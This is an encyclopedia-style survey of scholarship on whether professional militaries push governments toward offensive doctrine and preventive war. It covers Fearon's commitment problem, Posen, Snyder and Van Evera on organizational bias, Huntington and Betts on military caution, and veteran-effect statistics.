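# Military organizations' preference for offensive and preventive war

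## Preventive war, offensive doctrine and military advice

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether professional militaries push their governments toward attack. Some argue that militaries favor offensive plans, early mobilization and preventive war because these serve the organization's interests, such as autonomy, money and prestige. Others find that soldiers are more cautious than civilians about starting wars, and still others emphasize domestic politics and national culture. Much of the evidence comes from Europe before 1914 and from the Cold War. The question is still relevant because defense officials in the United States and China may one day have to advise their leaders on a rival that is pulling ahead in artificial intelligence.

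### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. It launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike and that striking first is an advantage. In 1967, Israel attacked Egypt's airfields when its leaders thought war was imminent anyway. In 1981, it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), classes the airfield raid as preemptive and the reactor raid as preventive. He applies the distinction to any use of force, from a single air strike to all-out war.

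Levy built on a footnote in Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), an article on the origins of the First World War. Van Evera wrote that in a preemptive war either side gains by moving first, while in a preventive war one side foresees an adverse shift in power and attacks to avoid a harder fight later. He called the period before such a shift a window of opportunity for a state that is stronger now than it will be later, and a window of vulnerability for one that is weaker now. Levy accepts most of this but argues that both sides can have a preventive motive. He suggests that before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France may have feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about the effects of French army reforms.

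Levy's later article, *Preventive War* (2011), defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative power. This leaves out wars over lost prestige or a declining international order, which some other writers include. Levy also prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than preventive wars, because he can think of no war that the motive alone was sufficient to cause. A state with that motive may try to provoke its rival into firing first, so that the rival takes the blame.

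*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, attributes much of the distinction between preemption and prevention to moral preference. This is partly right, since only "preemptive" sounds like self-defense, but the two also call for different judgments. An adviser judges whether an attack is coming next week from evidence such as troop movements and intercepted orders. Judging where the balance of power will stand in five years requires a forecast, which leaves far more room for the adviser's own leanings.

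### Why a shift in power can lead to war

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows how a shift in power can prevent this. Suppose B is stronger today, but A will be stronger tomorrow. A could promise to keep today's terms after it has grown stronger, but no higher authority can enforce this promise, and B can foresee that A will benefit from demanding more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, A's chance of winning a war rises from p₁ to p₂, war causes B a loss of c, and each side values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Even if A gives B everything for now, B does better by attacking whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Roughly, B attacks if its expected decline is large compared with the losses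 a war would cause it.

On Fearon's account, B fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A. B need not expect A to attack it later, and neither state is greedy or misinformed. Fearon's example is Austria-Hungary in 1914. Russia could not have bound itself to stay out of the Balkans once its army had grown, so a promise to do so was hardly worth proposing. One solution is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength, which he notes European powers sometimes did by letting rivals take compensating territory.

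Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism is at work in preemption and preventive war. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if its enemy does, and war costs each side 0.15 of the prize. The state will reject any settlement that gives it less than 0.45, and the enemy will reject any that gives the state more than 0.55, so both would accept a settlement within that range. If war costs each side only 0.05, no settlement is acceptable to both, because one side or the other would always gain by a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains actual wars, including that of 1914. He thinks it more likely that an advantage in striking first narrows the range of acceptable settlements and so makes other disputes harder to settle.

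Many declining states have not started preventive wars. Levy points out that Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons. So the commitment problem supplies a motive, but whether a government acts on it depends on something else. Fearon's model cannot explain that difference because it treats each state as a single rational actor. In a note, Fearon sets aside cases in which civilian or military leaders would enjoy the benefits of a war while the population bore its costs, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Theories about military organizations start from what his model leaves out.

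### Doctrine, mobilization and civilian control

Military doctrine is the part of a state's strategy that covers how its armed forces will fight. Under an offensive doctrine, they aim to disarm the enemy by attacking. The standard example is Germany's Schlieffen Plan, which called for rapid attacks on Belgium, France and Russia. Under a defensive doctrine, they aim to deny the enemy its objectives, for example by holding a fortified border. Under a deterrent doctrine, they aim to discourage an attack by threatening to punish the attacker, as with nuclear missiles that could not stop an attack but could retaliate for it. Doctrine is separate from a state's political aims, so a government that is content with its borders may still plan to defend them by invading its neighbor.

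Mobilization means bringing forces from peacetime to war readiness and moving them to where they will fight. It can serve the same purpose as an attack without being one. Van Evera counts a mobilization as preemptive if leaders order it to get ahead of the enemy's attack or mobilization, and he includes the Russian mobilizations of 1914. The incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can move, how far a secret move would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these three factors is zero, the state has no such incentive.

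Civilian control is the ability of political leaders to set policy for the armed forces and enforce it. It varies in degree and depends on more than legal authority. Levy attributes the German army's influence in 1914 partly to political leaders who knew little about military planning and therefore deferred to the officers who did.

### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that "the military wants war" may have any of four things in mind:

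- Officers prefer offensive doctrine.
- Officers prefer to mobilize early in a crisis.
- Officers are more hawkish than civilians, meaning more inclined to favor threats or force over other responses.
- Officers recommend preventive war in particular.

An officer can hold any one of these preferences without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. In 1912 Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive" (quoted by Van Evera). This is about as strong as evidence on doctrine gets, but it doesn't show whether Joffre wanted France to start a war, or when. A general who presses for early mobilization may dread the war and only be afraid of fighting it with half an army. Hawkishness also differs from a preference for preventive war, since most decisions to use force (such as a blockade, a rescue or a reprisal raid)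 have nothing to do with a shifting balance of power. An officer could oppose nearly all of them to save the army for the one big war he expects, and still want that war sooner rather than later.

Civilian officials have also advocated preventive war. According to Silverstone's *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (2016), Secretary of Defense William Perry, a civilian, urged President Clinton in 1994 to bomb North Korea's nuclear facilities before the danger grew.

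The four may well be causally connected, but the connection has to be demonstrated. Van Evera proposes one link. Where attackers have the advantage, a small change in the ratio of forces greatly affects who can conquer whom, so windows of opportunity and vulnerability grow and waiting looks more dangerous. Officers who persuade a government that attack is easy may therefore make preventive war more attractive without proposing it. Levy cautions against overstating this effect. He argues that the balance between offense and defense matters most when two states are close in strength, which is when he expects the preventive motive to be weakest.

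### What an adviser can tilt

A simple calculation shows where military advice enters the decision to strike first. Suppose winning a war is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and continued peace is worth 0.6. War subtracts 0.2 whenever it comes. A state has a 0.7 chance of winning if it fights now and a 0.4 chance if it fights later. Striking now yields 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the state waits, it gets 0.6 if peace lasts and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if war comes. If q is the chance of that later war, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.4q, so striking looks better once q exceeds 0.25.

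The table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Striking now | Waiting | Striking looks better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4q | q is above 0.25 |
| Chance of winning now is 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4q | q is above 0.5 |
| Chance of winning later is 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.6q | q is above about 0.17 |
| Continued peace is worth 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 − 0.25q | always |
| A victory won by striking first is worth 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.6 − 0.4q | q is above about 0.78 |

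An adviser who raises the leader's estimate of q from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the better choice from peace to war, and nobody could prove either estimate wrong. A leader who thinks war is certain need only compare the odds of winning now with the odds later. Germany's chief of staff, the younger Moltke, reasoned this way in 1912 when he called war unavoidable and wanted it soon, though Levy adds that political leaders and the general public shared his fatalism.

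An adviser can also easily sway beliefs about how well a strike would work. Lowering the chance of winning now by a tenth doubles the threshold. Officers have an advantage over civilians on this question, because civilians can argue about a rival's intentions but are poorly placed to check an estimate of how many targets a raid would destroy. For a limited strike, Levy considers how likely and how damaging the enemy's reply would be, how much the strike would reduce the enemy's capabilities, and how soon the enemy could rebuild. An optimistic estimate of the damage means little if the enemy can restore the target within a few years.

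The last two rows are more political. When the expected peace is bad enough, striking wins even if no later war is coming, which is Fearon's point in miniature. The value of victory was Bismarck's objection when his generals pressed for preventive war: by Silverstone's account he never questioned their odds, and argued that even a victorious Germany would end up with more enemies than before. (The table assumes that a later war, which Germany had not started, would carry no such penalty.)

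The calculations also assume that leaders are neutral toward risk, but they may not be. Levy cites psychological research in which people take risks to avoid losses, so a leader who expects only decline might strike at a lower q than the table gives.

### Who gives the advice

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the U.S. chain of command runs from the president through the civilian secretary of defense, who also uses the title secretary of war, to the combatant commanders who run operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, most of whom head a military service, advise but do not command. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), their chairman is the president's principal military adviser and must relay any written or spoken dissent that another chief submits.

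China's supreme military command is the Central Military Commission, led by Xi Jinping. It once had seven members and has had two active ones since the removals that AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported in August. The only general left is Zhang Shengmin, who also holds a post overseeing discipline in the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

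## The view that military organizations favor the offensive

The argument that militaries push states toward attack starts from their interests as organizations, and it does not require officers to be bloodthirsty. Militaries seek autonomy, money, prestige and less uncertainty, much as hospitals and tax offices do. On this view, militaries differ because planning to attack is usually their best way of getting these things.

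### Why attacking suits an army

The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), gives three main reasons why military organizations favor the offensive. One is that attackers can follow their own plan. A large army coordinates its parts through standard operating procedures, or fixed routines. The routines for trains, guns, fuel and signals fit together only if events go roughly as expected. Attackers choose the time and place, so they can do what they have rehearsed while the defenders improvise. Van Evera points out in *Militarism* (2001) that this appeals to officers even when attacking is harder, because they prefer a hard task they can plan to an easier one they can't.

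The rule has exceptions. John Carter (1998), in *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*, notes that in the First World War defense needed less planning than attack. But officers could still plan attacks further ahead, and in 1991 American officers could work out the first 72 hours of the air war against Iraq in great detail before it began.

Posen's second reason is that offensive strategies bring militaries more money. Attacking usually takes more troops and equipment than defending, so a government that adopts an offensive strategy has to pay for a larger force. Van Evera notes that this puts officers in an awkward position, because they must argue that attack is easy when the government is choosing a strategy and hard when it is setting the budget. The argument from money is weaker for air forces. Infantry can wait in trenches, but fighters defend nothing while they are on the ground,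 so Carter reasons that a country relying on fighters for defense needs a large force at the ready anyway. An offensive doctrine mainly gives an air force a different kind of aircraft, such as long-range bombers.

The third reason is that an offensive strategy gives officers more freedom from civilian interference. Under a defensive strategy, a government expects the war to end in a bargain, so politicians will want a say in operations that affect the bargaining. If the aim is to destroy the enemy's army, they have less reason to interfere until their own army has won. Complex operations also give officers more freedom, because ministers have to rely more on the officers who planned them and who control most of the secret information about them.

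Posen also points to professional pride. In a line that Carter quotes, he says that defense turns soldiers from specialists in victory into "specialists in attrition", and deterrence turns them into "specialists in slaughter". Scott Sagan later used similar reasoning to argue that officers also lean toward preventive war.

These reasons imply that officers will favor whatever helps their own service, which is not necessarily attack. In the 1930s, the U.S. Navy wanted a forward strategy in East Asia that required a big fleet, while the U.S. Army wanted to defend the American continent, which required a big army. Van Evera rightly cites both as cases of services arguing for their own growth, but only the Navy's plan was offensive.

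A preference for attack does not prove bias, because attacks sometimes work. Israel won quickly by attacking in 1967, and so did Germany against France in 1940. Carter therefore reserves "cult of the offensive" for cases in which officers stick to attack despite having evidence at the time that it is likely to fail.

### How honest planners go wrong

Posen's officers mostly know what they want. Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) is more interested in how planners fool themselves. A planner should start from the government's aims, the geography, the available weapons and the balance of forces. Snyder describes three sources of bias in that calculation:

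- **Organizational interest.** Planners resist conclusions that threaten their army's standing or its idea of what it is for. The greater the threat, the stronger the resistance.
- **Professional preconceptions.** Information about a future war is always patchy, and planners fill the gaps with what their training has taught them to expect.
- **The need to simplify.** Thousands of people have to learn a doctrine, so its authors cut it down to a few rules. The qualifications are the first thing to go, and a mild leaning toward attack hardens into a principle.

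Carter expects interest to prevail when the army's basic identity is at stake, and simplification to prevail in armies with powerful central institutions. Rational calculation should prevail when the evidence for attack or defense is indisputable, which it seldom is in peacetime.

One especially dangerous error is that planners who see no alternative to an operation may persuade themselves that it will succeed. Snyder calls this treating the necessary as possible, and applies the idea to Germany's war plan of 1914. Carter suggests that the same error may have contributed to the German attempt to supply an encircled army at Stalingrad by air in the winter of 1942–43.

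Snyder gives different causes for different countries' offensive strategies. He treats France's as a way for the army to defend itself as an institution, and explains Russia's partly by bureaucratic politics. This is more believable than a single cause for every country, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a historian who already knows what an army decided can usually find some bias to explain it.

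Limiting weapons may therefore not be enough to keep a crisis stable. Doctrine may follow the army's needs more closely than it follows the technology, so, as Snyder warns, doctrine can be destabilizing even when the weapons are not.

### France, Britain and Germany between the wars

Posen tested the organizational argument against balance of power theory, which holds that governments watch their rivals' strength and adapt their own forces as the danger grows. He compared the two on three features of doctrine: whether it was offensive, defensive or deterrent; how well it fitted the government's political aims; and how innovative it was. If officers' interests determined doctrine, it should be offensive, poorly matched to policy and slow to change.

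Germany fits only in part. Blitzkrieg, its method of rapid armored attack, was certainly offensive, but it was also new, and officers protecting their careers and routines are supposed to resist new methods. France is a plain failure for the theory's central prediction. Its army adopted the defensive doctrine that people associate with the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications. (Elizabeth Kier later explained this doctrine by French domestic politics and the army's own culture.)

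Britain shows both the strength of the organizational argument and its limits. Posen found that each British service argued for the doctrine that would bring it the most money and autonomy. For the Royal Air Force, this meant bombing. The 1917 report that led to the RAF's creation predicted that air attack might become the main form of war, which was also the best argument for having a separate air force. Hugh Trenchard, who led the service in the 1920s, relied on this argument when the army and navy threatened its independence. By the end of the decade, according to Carter, RAF doctrine left out practically every mission except strategic bombing.

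It lacked the means to carry out this doctrine. In 1937 the head of Bomber Command reported that he might lose his entire force in even a modest offensive against Germany. Civilians, meanwhile, demanded that the service spend less on bombers and more on fighters, but the air staff resisted. As late as May 1940, Van Evera writes, the air staff tried to shut down production of the Spitfire and the Hurricane, the fighters that won the Battle of Britain a few months later.

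Others shared the airmen's doubts about defense. A government committee concluded in 1925 that Britain had only a slim chance of stopping an air attack. Organizational interest better explains why the air staff was so slow to give up its error than why it made the error in the first place.

Posen concluded that balance of power theory was more useful than organization theory. As the danger grew in the 1930s, Europe's civilian leaders tightened their control over their armed forces, and Britain got an air defense system that its air force had not wanted to pay for. His book therefore supports the organizational view less strongly than its reputation might suggest. It gives good reasons to expect officers to ask for offensive doctrine, but it also shows with good evidence that a frightened government can refuse.

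### Selling force without wanting war

Posen and Snyder mainly explain doctrine, while Van Evera tries to explain war. He argues that professional militaries cause wars they do not want. They want civilians to fund military forces but not to use them. But civilians will fund them only if they believe that force may be needed and that it works, and a government that believes both is closer to using it.

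Officers have unusually strong reasons to argue for a larger military. An artillery officer has only one possible employer, whereas a government lawyer can move to a private firm. Most officers also face retirement in mid-life because there are so few senior posts, and a growing army creates more of those posts. Van Evera cites Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who found in 1971 that the U.S. military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War.

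Officers are also well placed to persuade because they have the prestige of the uniform and more money for publicity than a foreign ministry. Above all, they control most of the information about military matters. President Kennedy once told aides that he had to read the newspapers to find out what was happening in Vietnam.

Van Evera lists eight misperceptions that militaries spread. Among other things, they exaggerate the hostility of rival states, the ease and profits of conquest, the advantage of striking first, and the size of windows of opportunity and vulnerability. They underrate the costs of war. They also suggest that threatened countries will give in, when such countries more often band together. Most of these beliefs make fighting now look better than waiting. For instance, a leader who expects other countries to give in will overlook the coalition that might form against the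 winner.

Van Evera expects officers to exaggerate a threat when it justifies more of the forces they already have, and to play it down when meeting it would force them to change or make them look bad. In 1957 the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff warned that the Soviet Union would soon have more strategic bombers than the United States, but in 1960 the American force was more than eleven times as large. Soviet generals of the early Cold War played down the American nuclear threat because answering it would have meant moving money from tank armies to missiles. In Vietnam, American military intelligence put the Viet Cong at 270,000 when the CIA's figure was 600,000, and the lower number made the war seem to be going well. Professional caution could explain why officers exaggerated the bomber threat, but not why they underestimated the other two.

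Van Evera describes three ways such ideas can lead to war. In the first, which he considers the most important, officers persuade civilians to adopt them. Before 1914 the German navy planted thousands of newspaper articles and sent professors around the country to lecture in favor of a bigger fleet. By 1906 the Navy League, which campaigned for the same cause, had more than a million members.

On the second path, which he calls blowback, officers repeat their arguments so often that they come to believe them and begin to press for war themselves. He sees this in imperial Germany and in Japan before 1945. On the third path, officers persuade the government to adopt offensive or preemptive doctrines and forces, which make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody wants war. His examples are the continental powers before 1914 and the Soviet Union.

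### Do soldiers profit from war?

Van Evera contrasts his theory with an older and simpler one, that soldiers start wars because they benefit from them. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that officers want promotion, which comes when the army grows, as it does in wartime. The economist Joseph Schumpeter claimed in 1919 that capitalism had made war largely obsolete and that professional militaries kept war going to justify their existence. Van Evera nearly reverses Schumpeter's argument. In his view, industrial capitalism created the danger because its division of labor produced specialized militaries with their own interests.

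Van Evera raises two objections to the older theory. One is that there is no evidence that militaries gain from war as organizations, or think they do. He quotes a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies", and American naval officers who thought the Civil War had ruined their navy. This doesn't quite answer Tocqueville, whose point was about the careers of individual officers. Van Evera himself says that the growth of a military can rescue an officer's career, and war is one way for it to grow. He also quotes a Japanese admiral, Suetsugu Nobumasa, who said in 1934 that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget". Suetsugu's aim was the budget, but he seems to have been willing to accept a war to get it.

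The second objection is a rough count of what officers advised. Van Evera's main cases are these:

| Case | What officers did | Does it count as evidence of an innate preference for war? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1905–1914 | Pressed for war | No, blowback |
| Austria-Hungary, 1906–1914 | Pressed for war with Serbia | No, blowback |
| Russia, 1912 and 1914 | Pressed for war | No, blowback |
| Japan, 1894–1941 | Pressed for wars with China, Russia and the United States | No, blowback |
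| Israel, 1956 and 1967 | Pressed for war | Yes |
| Egypt and Jordan, 1967 | Pressed for war | Yes |
| Nazi Germany, late 1930s | Were more cautious than Hitler's government | Counts against it |
| Finland, 1939 | Marshal Mannerheim tried to hold civilians back | Counts against it |
| Italy, 1940 | General Badoglio advised Mussolini against war | Counts against it |

He also puts Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and perhaps France before 1914 in the blowback group, and mentions that Soviet commanders opposed the invasion of Afghanistan. He concludes that, outside the blowback cases, soldiers and civilians think about war in much the same way. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and says nobody has done a full survey.

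### Is it fair to leave out the blowback cases?

The result depends heavily on whether the blowback cases are included. If each government counts once and France is included, officers pressed for war in ten cases and urged restraint in four. Without the blowback cases, they pressed for war in three and urged restraint in four.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving these militaries out, because a study of whether soldiers have an innate taste for war should exclude soldiers who acquired it from propaganda. But Van Evera says only that these militaries "may well have" absorbed their own message. His evidence of this blowback is that they were unusually active in shaping public opinion, and a military that already wanted war would have been active too.

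The timing is also a problem for his argument. By his own account, Prussian and German officers pressed Bismarck for preventive wars almost continually between 1862 and 1890. The navy's press campaign, his most detailed example of German military propaganda, came after Bismarck had left office. Japanese officers wanted war with China in 1894, long before the campaign of the early 1930s that he credits with turning Japanese opinion against arms control. The officers may have persuaded themselves earlier by other means, but he would have to show that. Until someone does, his count is better evidence that officers vary a great deal than that they have no leaning toward war.

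Whether generals are born hawkish or become so matters little to a leader taking their advice in a crisis, but it matters more for preventing hawkishness. If officers learn to want war, they can also learn not to, and Van Evera thinks modest measures are enough. He attributes the absence of militarism in Germany today partly to officer training that covers the results of the army's past political activism.

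### How far the theory reaches

Van Evera concedes that his theory explains few wars. It explains little about the centuries before industrialization, when there were hardly any professional militaries with separate interests. Even among modern states, he finds only two full cases of militarism, imperial Germany and imperial Japan, and a number of milder ones that arguably include the United States early in the Cold War. He defends the theory by pointing to the size of the wars it does explain, since Germany was central to the First World War and Japan to the Pacific half of the Second.

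Van Evera thinks full militarism is rare because it requires several conditions at once. The military must live apart from civilian society, and the country must be unaware of the danger and have no strong taboo on officers entering politics. The country must also be a great power or an isolated one, because a small state with allies tends to respond to a threat by seeking their help, which does not increase its army's budget. The Soviet Union met some of these conditions. Its officers held very militaristic views, but the Communist Party forbade them to spread those views to the public. In Israel, officers strongly influence public opinion but live among civilians, and Van Evera judges that they have not used that influence to militarize the country.

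Van Evera and Posen disagree about how a foreign threat affects the military's influence. Van Evera expects danger to increase it, because an insecure state builds a larger and more prestigious army, and he cites Germany before 1914, which had strong neighbors and few natural barriers. Posen expects danger to make civilians pay attention and take charge, as they did in the 1930s. Van Evera accepts that account of the 1930s but calls the decade an anomaly, since civilians who remembered the First World War were unusually wary of their generals. Posen's three cases cannot settle the disagreement, because France, Britain and Germany were all in danger and all remembered the war.

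## The view that soldiers are more cautious than civilians

Van Evera thinks soldiers and civilians are about equally willing to go to war, leaving aside militaries that believed their own propaganda. Samuel Huntington, by contrast, argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), a founding study of civilian control, that a professional officer is usually among the last people in a government to want a war.

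### Huntington's military mind

Huntington inferred the military outlook from the officer's job of protecting the state by force, not from surveys of officers. He concluded that a gloomy outlook would suit that job. Such an officer thinks conflict is permanent, judges rivals by their capabilities rather than their stated intentions, and prepares for the worst. He never feels that he has enough weapons, so he is in no hurry to fight. In Huntington's account, politicians and the public start wars, and soldiers try to dissuade them.

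Huntington's officer, like Van Evera's, overstates threats and wants a larger budget but does not want war. The two scholars disagree about how such officers affect civilians. Van Evera thinks their years of warnings about the enemy make a government readier to fight, while Huntington expects their advice in a crisis to restrain it. Both effects could be real, since officers give the warnings over decades and the crisis advice within a week.

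Huntington allowed one exception, writing that a soldier may favor preventive war if war with a particular country is bound to come and the odds are getting worse. He thought this unusual, because war at any time adds to the dangers a state faces. But an officer who assumes the worst about a rival is quite likely to decide that war with it is bound to come. So we can infer less than one might expect about officers' views on preventive war from evidence that they dislike war in general.

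### Why officers might hold back

The simplest explanation for officers' caution is that they know what war is like. Some have fought in one, and all must carry out whatever the government decides. They also expect to be blamed for a defeat, which can damage an army's reputation for a generation, long after the politicians who ordered the war have left office. Todd Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* (2004) raises the possibility that officers are careful only where civilians can punish them for failure.

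Officers also want to keep their forces ready for the war they consider most important, and a small war uses up troops, ammunition and training time. They sometimes protect readiness even when a new mission brings in money. In the 1980s Pentagon leaders resisted a large role in stopping drug smugglers, although military spending on the task grew from $4.9 million in 1982 to $1.1 billion in 1991. Their resistance counts against the view that armies mainly want bigger budgets. Posen can explain it more easily because he also expects officers to defend their autonomy and their idea of what an army is for.

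Finally, officers want a clear aim and plenty of force. Without a clear aim they can't tell when they have won, and without enough force they may still be fighting when the public loses patience.

### American advice in the Cold War

Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), examined the advice behind twenty American decisions about intervention and ten about escalation, including those on Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. He found that officers were generally no more eager than civilians to intervene. Once the United States was fighting, they were more likely than civilians to want to use greater force, and to use it sooner. They had the most influence on intervention when they opposed it. A president who goes to war against his generals' advice will have to answer for any defeat alone, whereas he can reject their advice to fight and say that he kept the peace.

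The deliberations over Indochina in 1954 show how this worked. That spring, Vietnamese communist forces, the Vietminh, surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and his French counterpart discussed a plan for as many as 300 American aircraft to bomb the besiegers. David Petraeus, then an army major and later the commander of American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, describes how the other chiefs responded in *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina* (1987).

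| Officer | Position | View of the air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Radford | Chairman, from the Navy | In favor |
| Nathan Twining | Air Force chief | In favor of one strike, on terms France was unlikely to accept |
| Robert Carney | Navy chief | Noncommittal |
| Lemuel Shepherd | Marine Corps commandant | Against, as an "unprofitable adventure" |
| Matthew Ridgway | Army chief | Firmly against |

The two men who most favored bombing came from services that would have carried it out. Ridgway was sure that his ground troops would have to follow the aircraft. A vice admiral in the defense secretary's office had made the same point some months earlier: "One cannot go over Niagara Falls in a barrel slightly."

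Ridgway also supplied numbers in an Army paper for the National Security Council in early April. It estimated that victory would take the equivalent of seven to twelve American divisions, depending on whether the French stayed and whether China intervened. Air support alone would require 500 fighter-bomber sorties a day. The Army could send two divisions in 30 days and five more over the next 120, but for a considerable time it would be much less able to meet its NATO commitments. Atomic weapons would not reduce the number of troops needed.

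Eisenhower did not intervene, but how much Ridgway influenced him is hard to say. Ridgway later wrote that the Army's position played a considerable and perhaps decisive part. Congressional leaders, however, would not support intervention without allies, and Britain refused to join. Petraeus thinks the British refusal was decisive in the effort to save Dien Bien Phu, and that military misgivings and politics together probably explain the president's choice. He also notes that a team of Army experts sent to Indochina did not report until July, two months after the garrison fell, which contradicts the popular story that their report prevented intervention.

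### Caution learned in Korea

The chiefs had just been through the Korean War, which ended in a truce in 1953. The US government had limited the war for fear of a larger one with China and the Soviet Union. It allowed American pilots to bomb only the southern halves of the bridges over the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and barred them from chasing enemy planes back to their bases in Manchuria. Public support fell as the fighting dragged on. Journalists later gave the name "Never-Again Club" to the Army generals who came home determined not to fight another war like it in Asia.

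These generals drew different lessons from Korea. Betts, borrowing two labels from the sociologist Morris Janowitz, distinguishes "absolutists", who thought the limits on that war had been foolish, from "pragmatists", who thought they had been necessary. The absolutists opposed a limited war in Indochina because they wanted any war to be quick and decisive. The pragmatists opposed it because Eisenhower had cut conventional forces to rely on nuclear weapons, and they wanted to keep the remaining forces for Europe.

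The pragmatists thought a commitment in Asia was possible only if the Army grew dramatically. That may have been sound military judgment, but it is also what the organizational view would predict from an army that was losing money to the Air Force. Cautious advice can therefore serve an organization's interests as well as aggressive advice can. The case shows that officers sometimes restrain civilians, but they may do so for selfish reasons.

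Although the chiefs wanted to avoid a small war in Indochina, they were prepared to recommend a much larger one. On May 26, after the garrison had fallen, they advised that Indochina had no decisive military objectives and that sending more than token forces would be a serious diversion. But if the United States did fight, they favored attacking China, which they saw as the source of communist power, and using atomic weapons where militarily advantageous. Ridgway himself had called China the immediate source of the Vietminh's strength.

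### Why the advice changes once fighting begins

An officer can reasonably oppose a war and then want to expand it. An army can avoid defeat by staying out of a war, but once it is fighting it has to do well, and more troops and fewer restrictions seem to help. In Korea, every American general who directed the war except Ridgway shared Douglas MacArthur's desire for a military victory.

Van Evera adds that militaries tend to be pessimistic about future wars during peacetime but too optimistic about a war once they are in it, so they favor continuing wars they have already lost or cannot win. This tendency has exceptions, but it fits Betts's findings on escalation better than the idea that combat makes soldiers gentle.

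The pattern held after Vietnam. In *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989), Petraeus reviewed the cases since 1973 in which the United States considered using force. He found that the military was neither the most warlike nor the most powerful participant in these decisions. He added that the officers were not doves. They often influenced whether the United States intervened, sometimes while trying to stay out of that decision, and they had considerable influence over how it would fight.

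### The Weinberger and Powell tests

In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members, who were there on a peacekeeping mission that the Joint Chiefs had opposed. The following year Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, proposed six tests for sending American forces into combat:

- The vital interests of the United States or its allies are at stake.
- The government commits enough force to win, and intends to win.
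- It has clear political and military objectives.
- It keeps checking that the size of the force fits the objectives.
- It has reasonable assurance of support from Congress and the public.
- It has tried everything else first.

Weinberger was a civilian, and so was his main opponent, Secretary of State George Shultz, who thought diplomacy needed a more usable threat of force. But Weinberger's tests matched what many officers had concluded from Vietnam. General Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant, put forward a looser version in 1992 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He asked whether the objective was important and clear, whether nonviolent means had failed, whether force would achieve the objective and at what cost, and how the situation would develop afterward.

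A peacekeeping mission tends to fail Weinberger's first test, which requires a vital interest. A preventive war against a rising great power would pass it easily, since few interests are more vital than avoiding domination by a rival. Such a war would have more trouble with his last test, which requires that force be a last resort, because a government that attacks years before the danger arrives still has alternatives. It would have even more trouble with General Powell's final question, which resembles Bismarck's objection that a victorious Germany would only have more enemies.

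The tests therefore do not rule out preventive war, and their result depends heavily on who applies them. An officer who believes that the opportunity to attack is passing could argue that diplomacy has already failed and that delay will make victory harder.

### Veterans in office

Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi have used surveys and statistics to test the view that soldiers are more cautious than civilians. In the late 1990s they helped survey civilian leaders, the general public and promising mid-career officers. *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (Feaver and Gelpi 2013) reports that civilian leaders who had never served were five times as likely as the officers to call meeting humanitarian needs abroad a "very important" use of the military. Most of the officers tended to call such missions "somewhat important".

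The two groups differed even more about how to fight. Civilians who had never served were far more likely than the officers to want force applied gradually, with limits to reduce the risk of escalation, while the officers preferred to use it decisively. Civilian veterans fell between the two but were closer to the officers.

Gelpi and Feaver (2002) studied American militarized disputes from 1816 to 1992 in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?* to see whether these opinions affect policy. They compared the share of veterans in the Cabinet and Congress with how often the United States started a dispute and how much force it then used. With more veterans in office, the country was less likely to start disputes but used more force in those it did start. They call the effects substantial even after controlling for the usual causes of conflict. This is the best statistical evidence for the caution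 thesis, and it matches Betts's case studies on both points.

The study's evidence is still about veterans. A senator who served for three years in his twenties has no military budget to defend and no promotion to win, and has spent most of his life in politics. The study should detect whether military experience makes people cautious, but it would miss any pressure to attack that comes from the organization's interests, since people who have left no longer share them. The share of veterans also rises after a major war and falls as that generation retires, so it is hard to separate their influence from the whole country's memory of the war.

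The effect also does not appear everywhere. *Out of the Service, Into the House* notes that earlier studies of voting in Congress found no substantial gap between veterans and other members. Feaver and Gelpi themselves point to Senator John McCain, a veteran who wanted military action in Syria, and President Obama, who never served and was reluctant.

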